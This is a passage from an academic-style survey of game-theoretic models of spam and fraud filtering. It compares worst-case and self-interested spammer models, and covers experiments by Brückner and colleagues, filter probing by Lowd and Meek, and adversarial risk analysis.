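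Action on payments lowers *R*(*v*) for advertisements and leaves the model's other numbers unchanged, but it can increase the harm to recipients. Suppose the filter is blocking 70% of phishing, so spammers send advertisements and earn 0.7 per message. A campaign against payments then cuts the revenue from a delivered advertisement from 1 to 0.1, roughly the fall that the spammer described. Sending advertisements now earns only 0.07 per message, while phishing still earns 0.6, so spammers who can switch to phishing will do so. Their revenue per message falls from 0.7 to 0.6, but the harm to recipients rises from 0.7 to 6.

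The harm-to-revenue ratio is now 10 for both kinds, so the game is again strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The filter should go back to *q* = 20/21, which limits the harm to 0.952 and the spammer's revenue to 0.095. If sending a message costs more than 0.095, spamming is no longer worthwhile and the harm falls to zero. Action on payments is therefore most useful together with a filter that also blocks the alternatives. Real spammers may not switch so easily, since phishing takes different skills and carries different legal risks.

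Raising the cost of every message makes all kinds of message less profitable by the same amount, so it doesn't have this side effect. With the filter at *q* = 0.7 and the original revenues, an extra cost of 0.2 reduces the spammer's profit per message without changing the harm from each message sent. Once the cost exceeds 0.7, the spammer stops. Kanich and colleagues thought the profits of Storm's pharmacy campaign might be thin enough for new defences to threaten them.

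### The bound that a worst-case model still gives

Someone who prefers worst-case models can reply that the filter's guarantee still holds. At *q* = 20/21, the average harm per message cannot exceed 0.952, regardless of the spammer's revenue.

This reply is correct, but whether the guarantee is worthwhile depends on how well the designer knows what spammers earn. Compared with the cautious filter, setting *q* at 0.7 lowers the loss by about 0.25 units per message if spammers choose advertisements, but raises it by 5.05 if they choose phishing. The cautious filter is therefore better on average if the designer thinks the chance of phishing is above about 1 in 21. A designer with better information about revenues may put that chance much lower, in which case the cautious filter is worse on average.

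The guarantee also applies only to the outcomes included in the model. If the designer counts only catches and evasions, as Farokhi does, the minimax filter under the same limit on false alarms blocks half of the phishing and half of the advertisements, so the evasion rate is at most 0.5. But phishing then earns 1 per message sent and advertisements 0.5, so spammers choose phishing. The evasion rate is still 0.5, but the harm is 10 per message, more than ten times what a filter designed to minimize the worst-case harm would allow.

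## Worst-case and self-interested spammer models tested on real email

Planning for a malicious spammer gives a filter's designer a worst-case guarantee, but it may let more spam through than necessary if spammers only want to make money. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer tested this on real email in three papers between 2009 and 2012, the last with Christian Kanzow. They trained some filters against a simulated spammer who wants the filter to do badly and others against one who wants messages delivered, then compared them on later mail. The filters trained against the self-interested spammer usually did better. But most of the comparisons changed more than the spammer's aims, and in the comparison that came closest to changing only those aims, the two kinds of filter did about equally well.

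### What each player minimises

In all three papers the filter gives each message a score and labels it spam if the score is above zero. Each player's cost is again a loss, which depends on the scores, plus a regulariser. If every message counts equally, the costs in the two later papers are

filter's cost = average filter's loss + (ρ_F/2) × (squared size of the filter's weights),

sender's cost = average sender's loss + (ρ_S/2) × (average squared size of the edits).

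A large ρ_F keeps the filter simple, and a large ρ_S makes editing expensive.

The natural loss for the filter is 1 for each error, and for the spammer it is 1 for each caught message. On any spam message these add up to 1, as in Farokhi's proof, so wanting delivery and wanting the filter to fail are the same aim. Error counts jump at the threshold, however, which makes them hard to optimise. Brückner and his co-authors therefore used surrogate losses, which are smooth quantities that stand in for the error count. For a spam message with score *z*, the main ones are

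filter's loss = log(1 + *e*^(−*z*)),

self-interested spammer's loss = log(1 + *e*^*z*),

opposed spammer's loss = −log(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

| Score of the spam message | Filter's loss | Self-interested spammer's loss | Opposed spammer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (clearly caught) | 0.05 | 3.05 | −0.05 |
| 0 (on the threshold) | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| −3 (clearly delivered) | 3.05 | 0.05 | −3.05 |

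The self-interested spammer gains 2.36 from bringing a caught message down to the threshold, and another 0.64 from lowering its score from 0 to −3, although the message would get through anyway. For the opposed spammer, these two values are reversed. The opposed spammer therefore puts most effort into making delivered spam look even more innocent, which would gain a real spammer nothing. When all spam messages count equally, the two models are different smooth versions of the same aim, so comparing them partly tests which smooth version works better.

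The papers also treat legitimate mail differently. In 2009 the simulated spammer could not alter it. In the later papers, the filter's opponent represents all senders, including legitimate ones. Legitimate senders want their mail delivered, and the filter is meant to deliver it, so a self-interested sender has little reason to change it. At the equilibria computed in 2012, this sender added or deleted at most about one word per legitimate message on average, but added up to 24 words and deleted up to 31 per spam message.

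### When there is only one equilibrium

When a game is not constant-sum, it matters whether it has more than one equilibrium. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer stated a theorem that guarantees exactly one if both losses are smooth and convex, one loss rises with the score while the other falls, and both regularisers are strictly convex. The theorem sets no minimum for the penalties.

Kanzow found a mistake in the proof, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer withdrew the proof in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012). The proof uses a matrix that describes how the players' incentives change as they move. It splits this matrix into a sum of two matrices whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts, then assumes that the sum has this property too, which need not be true. For example, 1 is the only eigenvalue of both the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix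 with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1), but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

The replacement theorem adds conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, as the filter's loss and the self-interested spammer's loss above do, and the penalties must be large enough. For Nash logistic regression, the version in which both players use these logistic losses, it is sufficient that

ρ_F × ρ_S ≥ *n* × (*c*_F1 *c*_S1 + … + *c*_Fn *c*_Sn),

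where *n* is the number of training messages, and *c*_Fi and *c*_Si are the weights that the filter and the sender give to message *i*. Each player's weights add up to 1. If every message has weight 1/*n*, the right-hand side is 1. With ρ_S = 8, the value that Brückner and colleagues used in most of their tests, ρ_F must then be at least 0.125. If editing is cheaper, ρ_S is smaller and the filter has to be simpler. They find this intuitive, because training mail is a poor guide to future mail when senders can change it a lot, and a complicated filter would fit the old mail too closely.

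They checked the condition by running their algorithms on 400 emails from different random starting points. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product of the penalties was up to four times too small. With larger shortfalls, some runs did not converge or reached different equilibria. The text gives these shortfalls as factors of 8 and 16, but the chart labels give 16 and 64. This doesn't disprove the 2009 theorem, because that theorem requires the two players' losses to move in opposite directions, and in the 2012 model they move together on legitimate mail.

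### Equal stakes and storage costs

The 2009 experiments used 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private ones from 2000 to 2007. Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 200 messages drawn from the oldest 6,000, then tested it on the rest in date order. They measured the probability that a filter gives a random spam message a higher score than a random legitimate one. The simulated spammer could strengthen or weaken each word in a spam message by up to half, but could not add new words.

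The opposed model did slightly better than the Nash model on the public mail, and the two did not differ significantly on the private mail. Both did significantly better than logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), two standard methods that ignore the spammer. The opposed and self-interested spammers could make the same edits, faced the same kind of penalty for them and could not alter legitimate mail. Of the comparisons in the three papers, this one comes closest to changing only the spammer's loss, and it does not support the self-interested model.

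In another test, Brückner and Scheffer assumed that an email provider eventually deletes the spam it catches but has to store everything it delivers, so the cost of missing a spam message is proportional to its file size. The spammer loses the same amount from every caught message. Missing a 100-kilobyte message therefore costs the provider 20 times as much as missing a 5-kilobyte one, but the spammer gains no more from it. Because the ratio of the provider's harm to the spammer's revenue varies between messages, the game is not equivalent to a zero-sum game when the filter can block messages separately.

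Here the Nash model gave a better trade-off between the storage used and the share of legitimate mail delivered at almost every threshold, often by several standard errors.

But the Nash model used file sizes in training, and the opposed model did not. Logistic regression and the SVM also improved when Brückner and Scheffer gave them the sizes, so part of the Nash model's advantage came from accounting for the cost of each error. The Nash model still outperformed these versions, which suggests that anticipating the spammer also helped. Brückner and Scheffer write that the opposed model cannot represent different costs for the two players. It could still represent the provider's costs if the filter's loss were weighted by file size and the spammer tried to maximize that weighted loss. They did not test such a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter gained from modeling the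 spammer as indifferent to file size.

### Filters that commit first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, changed the order of play so that the designer commits to a filter and the sender sees it before editing. The paper tests three losses for the sender. The worst-case sender's loss is the negative of the filter's loss, the logistic sender's is the self-interested loss above, and the linear sender's is the score itself, so a lower score is always better for the sender.

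They used four collections of email:

- 169,612 messages from an email service provider, 2007 to 2010
- 128,117 from mailing lists with spam added, 1999 to 2006
- 108,178 private messages, 2005 to 2010
- 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public test collection covering three months

For each method, Brückner and Scheffer trained 20 filters on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, and divided the remaining mail into 20 consecutive periods. They compared the methods by F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of spam caught and the share of flagged mail that is spam. A filter that catches 405 of 450 spam messages with 11 false alarms would have an F-measure of 0.935. With four collections and 20 periods, they compared each pair of methods 80 times and counted a win whenever the difference was statistically significant.

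The table gives wins and losses for the three commitment models. Invar-SVM is the worst-case method of Teo and colleagues.

| Sender's loss | Against the worst-case commitment model | Against Invar-SVM | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 48 to 9 | 30 to 18 | 16 to 14 |
| Linear | 46 to 17 | 23 to 20 | 17 to 33 |
| Worst-case | – | 10 to 39 | 2 to 57 |

Invar-SVM and the worst-case commitment model are both designed for the worst case, but Invar-SVM won their comparison 39 to 10. Something other than the assumption of malice must therefore have hurt the commitment model, so the 48 to 9 result is weaker evidence against worst-case planning than it appears.

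One possible cause is that the optimisation did not find the best filter for the worst-case model. The worst-case sender's loss and the filter's loss cannot both be convex, except in a trivial case, so the theorem that makes the logistic and linear versions practical to solve does not apply.

Another possible cause is how the model treats legitimate mail. The sender can edit legitimate messages too, and a worst-case sender gains when the filter mislabels them. The filter is therefore trained against senders who try to get their own legitimate mail, such as newsletters, marked as spam. The opposed spammer of 2009 could not do this, and the filter trained against that spammer did as well as the Nash model.

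Some of the linear model's gains may have a simpler explanation. When all messages have equal weight, the sender's best edit lowers every score by the same amount κ. If the filter also uses the standard SVM loss, the game is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins, which trains the filter to give spam a score of at least 1 + κ and legitimate mail a score of at most −(1 − κ). A designer could add this safety margin just because spam changes more than legitimate mail, without assuming anything about what spammers want. Brückner and Scheffer used the logistic loss for the filter in their tests, so the equivalence there is only approximate, but much of the linear model's success may still have come from the extra margin.

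Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), repeated the comparison with a version of Invar-SVM designed for spammers who delete words instead of rescaling them. The logistic model's record against Invar-SVM improved from 30 wins and 18 losses to 56 wins and 1 loss, and Invar-SVM's record against an ordinary SVM fell from 64 wins and 2 losses to 20 wins and 30 losses. So how the worst-case method compares with others depends heavily on which edits it is designed to handle.

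Even the two methods that ignore spammers ranked differently in the 2011 paper and the thesis. Logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 to 6 in the paper but lost 2 to 40 in the thesis, on the same collections. Differences in tuning may explain the reversal. Logistic regression's 48 to 9 record against the worst-case commitment model was the same in both.

### Nash filters against a simulated attack

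In 2012, Brückner and colleagues returned to games where both players move at once. They could not be sure that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they first simulated spammers who do. The filter and the sender each received a separate sample of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and the sender made the edits that were best at the computed equilibrium. The table shows average F-measures over 100 repetitions.

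| Collection | Logistic regression, unedited mail | Logistic regression, edited mail | Nash version, unedited mail | Nash version, edited mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the attack lowered the F-measure of logistic regression by 0.045 and did not lower that of the Nash version. But the Nash version scored 0.033 less than logistic regression if nobody edited the mail, and only 0.013 more if the sender did. It therefore scored higher on average only if the chance of the attack was above about 72%. On the mailing-list mail, it scored 0.003 less without the attack and 0.018 more with it, so a chance of about 14% was enough.

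This comparison favours the Nash filter because the sender makes exactly the edits the filter was trained against. It also doesn't compare assumptions about the spammer's aims, since logistic regression assumes no adversary.

### Nash filters on later mail

Brückner and colleagues then tested the filters on real mail in date order, using the same four collections and again counting significant wins. Nash logistic regression had 57 wins and 5 losses against Invar-SVM. The Nash support vector machine, which uses a smoothed version of the usual SVM loss, had 57 wins and 3 losses against Invar-SVM.

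The Invar-SVM in this test was again the version that expects deletions, and it lost to an ordinary SVM 30 to 20. It allowed for spammers deleting up to 25 words from each message but not for their adding any. The simulated sender in Nash logistic regression could do both, and on the provider's mail it added 22.5 words to the average spam message and deleted 31.2. This sender was also penalized for making edits, whereas Invar-SVM sets a fixed limit on them. Spammers had been adding innocent words since before 2004, so allowing for additions could explain much of the difference, whatever the spammer's motives.

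The Nash models also beat the ordinary SVM, 57 to 8 and 65 to 2. Their advantage was largest on the provider's mail and small on TREC 2007. Brückner and colleagues think spam hardly changed over the three months TREC 2007 covers, which would leave a model of changing spam little to improve.

The Nash models' advantage over the ordinary methods also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages of the provider's mail. Training a Nash model with one of the researchers' two algorithms took up to 150 times as long as training its ordinary counterpart. A large provider can train on far more than 3,200 messages, so it might gain little from these models, although the experiments did not test training sets that large.

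### The unknown cost of editing

The self-interested models need a value for ρ_S, which determines how far spammers will edit a message before it stops being worthwhile. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training filters on the oldest 2,000 messages, tuning the penalties on the next 2,000 and testing on everything later. Changing ρ_S made almost no difference on the tuning mail but a much larger difference on the later mail. They could estimate the filter's own penalty from the tuning mail, but they concluded that ρ_S is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or other knowledge of the senders.

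For the remaining tests, they fixed ρ_S at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, because these values generally did best on the tuning mail. The values don't measure how much a spammer loses by disguising spam. A designer who prefers a self-interested model because it is more realistic must still guess that amount.

Real spammers had also written the spam in the collections to get past the filters in use at the time, not the ones being tested. A worst-case filter is supposed to protect against spammers who find and exploit its weaknesses, so recorded mail cannot show the full value of that protection. The simulated spammer did adapt to the tested filters, but Brückner and his co-authors had assumed its aims.

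Spam also changes for reasons other than evasion. In the thesis, Brückner also tried giving old training messages more weight if they resembled newer mail, but this brought no significant improvement on three of the four collections. Brückner suggests that new campaigns may advertise completely different products, such as drugs instead of watches, and so resemble no old message. A filter that handles later mail better may just be coping better with new topics. None of the experiments had data on what spammers earned, what they paid for edits or what they were trying to achieve.

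### Later tests

Researchers have since removed some of the mathematical restrictions. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) lets both players choose their moves at random. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) returns to the commitment model. The 2011 version of that model assumes that the sender has only one best reply to each filter, once the messages are expressed in suitable numbers. The 2024 version lets the sender choose the probabilities with which words appear, so several replies can be equally good. The filter is chosen to do as well as possible against whichever of these replies harms it most.

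This model uses worst-case reasoning only to break ties. A sender who gains the same from two edits may choose the more harmful one, but will not give up any gain to cause harm. Benfield and colleagues report that the model predicted future data more accurately than the 2011 model in tests on spam emails and fake reviews. The sender pursues its own objective in both models, so the improvement is evidence against the earlier mathematical restrictions but provides little evidence about whether spammers are malicious.

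Other recent work focuses on computation. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (Cao, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for problems with this kind of tie-breaking that needs only first derivatives, and tests it on spam classification, among other problems. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) studies a commitment game with squared errors, in which the sender tries to pull each prediction towards a chosen target without changing the data too much. Finding the best filter in such games is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Faster algorithms make these models more practical, but information about spammers' costs is still missing.

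The mail in the 2009–2012 experiments dates from 1999 to 2010, long before spammers could use language models to rewrite each message. Language models probably make some edits much easier, which corresponds to a smaller ρ_S and a stronger sender in these models of spam. Filters have changed too, and *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the robustness of detectors built on language models as understudied.

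*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) analyzes 386 real phishing emails with SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Emails that departed from standard HTML, the code that formats a message, tended to get higher spam scores, probably because they triggered rules against malformed messages. A sender who knew this filter and chose the best response to it, as the commitment models assume, would have fixed the HTML. The senders may have been targeting other filters, or may just have been careless.

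## Partial information about the filter and about the spammer

Most of the models so far assume that each side knows the other's options and payoffs. In practice, spammers don't know exactly how a filter works, its operator doesn't know exactly what spammers want, and the two may disagree about how likely a message is to get through. A spammer who doesn't know the filter has to spend resources learning about it, and the operator doesn't gain what the spammer spends, so the payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total. If the operator is unsure what spammers want, the game is still constant-sum as long as every possible spammer gains what the operator loses. If the two sides disagree about the odds, the payoffs they expect can add up to more or less than the payoffs they will get.

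### Spammers who probe the filter

Dalvi and colleagues let their simulated spammer know the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied a spammer who learns about the filter by experiment. This spammer can send any message to a test account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. Each such test is called a membership query. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers.

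The spammer also has a cost for every possible message. The ideal message *x*\* makes the best sales pitch, and any other message *x* costs

*a*(*x*) = *a*₁|*x*₁ − *x*₁\*| + … + *a*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ\*|,

where *x*ᵢ is a feature of the message, such as whether it contains a certain word, and *a*ᵢ is how much changing that feature weakens the pitch. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. The spammer wants the cheapest message that the filter delivers and doesn't need to know anything else about the filter.

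Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can get this information from linear filters fairly easily. If features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If features only record whether words are present, finding out whether a particular word ever affects the label can be very hard. But when all changes cost the same, the spammer can still find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

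They tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The simulated spammer could add or remove 23,000 English words, a small part of the nearly 290,000 features the filters used. The median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter. More than half of the disguises took at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none took more than 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the label, about 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

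The search took medians of 261,000 and 119,000 queries. A spammer who tried only the 1,000 most common words needed 25,000 and 10,000, but had to make more changes to the message. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they point out that someone who knows about email could need far fewer queries.

Suppose the filter that has time for one check always checks links, and a spammer who doesn't know this puts half the fraud in links and half in attachments. Then 40% of the messages get through. After sending 20 test messages, the spammer switches entirely to attachments and 70% get through, which is 135 more of the day's 450. The filter loses those 135 messages, but if each test message cost as much as one delivery earns, the spammer's net gain is only 115. The two payoffs then add up to 20 less than the fixed total.

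If a spammer decides in advance how many probes to send, the cost of probing depends only on the spammer's own move, so the game is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Lowd and Meek's spammer instead probes until the search is finished, which took about twice as many queries against the naive Bayes filter as against the other filter. The cost then depends on the filter too, so a designer could hurt spammers by choosing a filter that takes more probes to search, even if it caught no more spam. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that a flagged probe can trigger rate limits, block lists or human review, so the cost of a probe also depends on the filter's answer. With costs like these, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game only in special cases.

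Operators can also choose how much to reveal. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a system that announces a set of possible rules and privately picks one of them. Their example is a firm that tells candidates its interviews will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. People in their model change their behaviour only if the change would get them accepted under every announced rule. A larger set therefore deters more people from changing, including some who deserve to be accepted, so neither full secrecy nor full disclosure is best in general. With the right amount of ambiguity, the system can be more accurate than if nobody responded to it.

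In most of the spam models discussed here, only spammers edit their messages. Secrecy therefore cannot deter deserving senders, so this argument against it does not apply.

### Spammers whose aims the operator doesn't know

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extended the model of Dritsoula and colleagues to an operator who doesn't know what the attacker wants. The operator assigns a prior probability to each of several types of attacker. An attacker of type *i* gains *U*ᵢ(*v*) if the filter delivers message *v* and loses *L*ᵢ(*v*) if the filter catches it. These amounts can be any functions of the message, so the model can represent ordinary spam, which earns nothing when caught.

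The operator's payoff is

−(share of attacks) × (attacker's payoff) − (share of legitimate mail) × (average cost of false alarms).

An operator who doesn't know the attacker's type therefore doesn't know how much they will lose from a missed message. Roussillon and Loiseau nevertheless treat the game as equivalent to a zero-sum one in their Lemma 1. As in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, giving the attacker a bonus equal to the false-alarm term makes the two players' interests exactly opposed, here for every type, and they remain opposed after averaging over the types. At equilibrium, the filter maximizes the lowest average payoff that attackers could force on it.

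Uncertainty about the spammer's aims does not by itself invalidate the constant-sum argument. The lemma holds because Roussillon and Loiseau assume that the operator loses whatever each type of attacker gains. They note that it would also hold if the operator lost a fixed multiple of that gain, for example if a bank bears only a fraction of what a fraudster steals.

The multiple can even differ between types, because each type compares only its own payoffs. The earlier example had no twin because the same spammer could switch between advertisements, with a harm-to-revenue ratio of 1, and phishing, with a ratio of 10. If advertisers and phishers are different people who cannot do each other's work, the two ratios do not rule out a twin.

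The model assumes that attackers know the operator's prior. They know their own type, but they need the prior to work out which filter to expect.

The equilibrium filter has a simple form. Suppose the operator wants to hold type *i* to an average gain of at most *G*ᵢ. Then the filter has to catch message *v* with a probability of at least

(*U*ᵢ(*v*) − *G*ᵢ) / (*U*ᵢ(*v*) + *L*ᵢ(*v*)).

If a phisher earns 4 from a delivered message and loses nothing when caught, capping its expected gain at 1 requires a catch probability of 0.75. For each message, the filter uses the highest probability that any type requires, or zero if none is positive. The operator therefore only has to choose one cap for each type, however many messages are possible. Lower caps reduce the harm from attacks but cause more false alarms.

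Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card payments made in Europe in September 2013. They replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated fraudster who keeps the amount of an undetected payment and gains nothing from a detected one. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction of its amount. The bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time when that fraction is 0.006 and about 10% of the time when it is 0.074. By the formula, the fraudster's average gain is capped at roughly €70 in the first case and €630 in the second. With a cap of €70, an attempt to steal €140 succeeds half the time and an attempt to steal €700 succeeds one time in ten, so trying to steal the larger amount doesn't increase the fraudster's average gain. The example has only one type of attacker, so it shows the form of the filter but not the effect of uncertainty.

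### When the two sides expect different results

Suppose a spammer thinks a message has a 0.8 chance of being delivered, while the filter's operator puts the chance at 0.3 and so expects to catch it with probability 0.7. Their expected payoffs add up to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Once the message has arrived or failed to arrive, the actual payoffs add up to 1 as usual. In general,

expected total = 1 + (spammer's probability of delivery − operator's probability of delivery).

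The total can also be too low. If the spammer expects a delivery rate of 0.2 and the operator fears 0.6, it is 0.6.

An expected total other than 1 doesn't necessarily change anyone's best move. If the spammer is more optimistic than the operator by 0.5 whatever they do, the total is 1.5 in every cell and the game is still constant-sum. If the gap depends on only one player's move, there is a zero-sum game with the same best moves. The four-cell test can fail only if the effect of one player's move on the gap depends on the other's move.

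Disagreement can still be valuable to a player who knows about it. The earlier filter, which has time for only one check, misses 10% of fraud in the place it checks and 70% in the other. Suppose spammers wrongly believe that the link check misses 30%. If the filter checks links just under 60% of the time, they will calculate that fraud is slightly more likely to get through in links, and put it there. Only about 34% of their messages will get through, or 153 a day, compared with 180 with the minimax filter. But if spammers have discovered the true rate, they will use attachments and get 207 through.

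Economists usually exclude such disagreements by assuming a common prior, which means that everyone starts with the same probabilities and beliefs differ only because people have received different information. *Data as Commodity* (2025) describes two well-known consequences. Players with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", and they will not make purely speculative bets with each other, because if both are known to accept a bet, one of them must expect to lose it. The spammer and the operator above would both bet on delivery at even odds, so if each knows what the other thinks, their beliefs cannot come from a common prior.

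The assumption is disputed. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) cites the statistician Leonard Savage's view that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in how confident they are in the same claim. The assumption is especially doubtful for spam, where neither side shares its data and each has reasons to mislead the other.

### Adversarial risk analysis

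Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, dropped the assumption that the two sides know each other's payoffs and beliefs. They advise only the filter, and they treat the spammer's decision as uncertain and forecast it instead of looking for an equilibrium.

The method first estimates from unaltered mail how common different messages are among spam and legitimate mail. It then draws random values for what the spammer gains from delivery, what the spammer loses from being caught and from editing a message, and how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to flag each version. For each draw, it finds the spammer's best edit. If the best edit turns message *x* into *x*′ in 300 of 1,000 draws, the method gives that edit a probability of 0.3.

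When *x*′ arrives, the filter adds up the possible originals, like the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, but weights each one by the probability of the edit:

probability of receiving *x*′ from a spammer = sum over originals *x* of (probability of *x* among spam) × (probability of editing *x* into *x*′).

The filter compares this with the probability of *x*′ among legitimate mail, allowing for how common spam is and how harmful each kind of error is. If the filter had exact information about the spammer's payoffs and beliefs, every edit would have a probability of 0 or 1.

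The main tests used 4,601 emails, each described by which of 54 words it contained, and a simulated spammer who could add one word. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the method was 91.9% accurate and missed 17.7% of the spam. A standard naive Bayes filter was 76.1% accurate and missed half of the spam. The table shows results from a harder test, in which the spammer could add up to two words, on three collections of email.

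| Collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, risk analysis | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

The gains are large, but the filters are far from usable. Even with risk analysis, the Enron filter mislabelled 13.2% of legitimate mail.

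Naveiro and colleagues also compared their risk-analysis filter with a game-theoretic filter that treats the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection as known exactly. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed values, the two did about equally well, and a risk-analysis filter that assumed too much uncertainty did worse. When the spammer's beliefs varied widely, risk analysis did better. However, the simulated beliefs varied around the assumed values, so the comparison tests whether the method can cope with random errors, but not whether it can cope with an operator's fundamental misunderstanding of what spammers want.

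The method does not require the payoffs to be opposed. In the tests, the spammer gained 5 from delivery, lost 5 when caught and lost 0.5 for adding a word. The spammer was also risk-seeking, which Naveiro and colleagues represent by applying an exponential function to these amounts. Adding a word therefore reduces the difference between delivery and capture by 22% instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The spammer then has less at stake in an edited message, but the filter loses just as much by missing it. If the filter can treat the edited and original versions separately, the game is not equivalent to any zero-sum game.

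This freedom requires the operator to specify many beliefs. The hardest to specify is the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection, because it depends on what the spammer thinks about the filter, including what the spammer thinks the operator believes about the spammer. This chain of beliefs can continue indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the operator has no more information and using a neutral distribution there.

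Computing is another burden. With 54 words and no restriction on edits, there are 2⁵⁴ versions of a message, or about 18 quadrillion. Even if the spammer can add only one word, the filter has to simulate the spammer's decision for every possible original. Considering a random half of the originals roughly halved the typical computing time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%, but considering only a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%. For demanding applications, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) presents a version that accounts for the adversary during training instead.

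### Who moves first

The order in which the players act also affects what they know. In the strict-or-lenient game with costs, the filter could gain by announcing that it would be strict slightly less often than one time in six. The table compares this commitment with others that spammers learn before they act.

| Probability of being strict | Spammer's reply | Filter's payoff | Filter's payoff in the zero-sum twin |
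|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain | −0.600 | −0.600 |
| Just under 1/6 | Plain | −0.558 | −0.558 |
| Just over 1/6 | Disguised | −0.708 | −0.558 |
| 1 | Disguised | −0.750 | −0.600 |

At equilibrium the filter gets −0.683 in this game and −0.558 in the twin, so the best commitment raises its payoff by 0.125 in this game but doesn't change it in the twin. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the minimax theorem to explain why commitment gains nothing in zero-sum games. In other games, committing to the best mixed strategy can help the leader, and it never hurts if the other player breaks ties in the leader's favour.

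The filter gains from the commitment, but the spammer's payoff stays at 0.517. At equilibrium, spammers disguise five messages in six at a cost of 0.15 each, an average of 0.125 per message. After the commitment they save this money, but about 56 fewer of the day's 450 messages get through.

The commitment works only if spammers believe it. An announcement alone is not convincing, because once spammers have stopped disguising their messages, the operator could raise the filter's payoff to −0.35 by always being strict. Spammers could check the commitment by probing the filter. This helps the filter, because spammers who discover how rarely it is strict stop using disguise. In a constant-sum game, nothing that spammers learn about the filter's strategy could make the filter better off.

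The operator also has to know how much disguise costs the spammer. If the true cost is 0.14 instead of 0.15, spammers will disguise their messages whenever the filter is strict more than 13.3% of the time. Being strict 16% of the time then gives the operator −0.708, which is worse than at the original equilibrium. Being strict 10% of the time is safer, because it deters disguise and gives the operator −0.575 as long as disguise costs more than 0.13.

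Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reverse the order. The attacker first chooses how to alter the spam, and the filter then adjusts to the altered spam, as happens when operators retrain a filter on recent mail. In one example, a hijacked computer sends spam, and a detector raises an alarm if the computer sends too many emails a day. The attacker can avoid detection by sending fewer emails, but then earns less. The operator can lower the threshold, but if it is too low, too many innocent computers set off the alarm. The two can reach a point where neither wants to change.

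In this model, each side knows the other's payoffs, but one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The filter minimizes the cost of its errors, while the attacker's profit from each delivered message falls the more the message is altered. That reduction applies only to messages that get through, so it depends on both players' moves, unlike the editing penalties that leave a game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues treat the zero-sum game as a special case, in which their solution is the minimax solution. They use the model to predict which features will stay useful after the attacker adapts, and show in simulations that a feature can be effective at first but not in the long run.

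The strict-or-lenient game shows how much the order can matter.

| Order of moves | Filter's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Filter commits first | −0.558 | 0.517 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | −0.683 | 0.517 |
| Spammer commits first | −0.683 | 0.558 |

A spammer who commits first sends plain spam just under one time in six, which is rare enough for the filter to stay lenient. The filter then avoids the losses that strictness causes, and the spammer gains because more messages get through. One spammer among many probably couldn't do this, since a filter responds to all the spam it receives.

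### When the operator can ignore the order of moves

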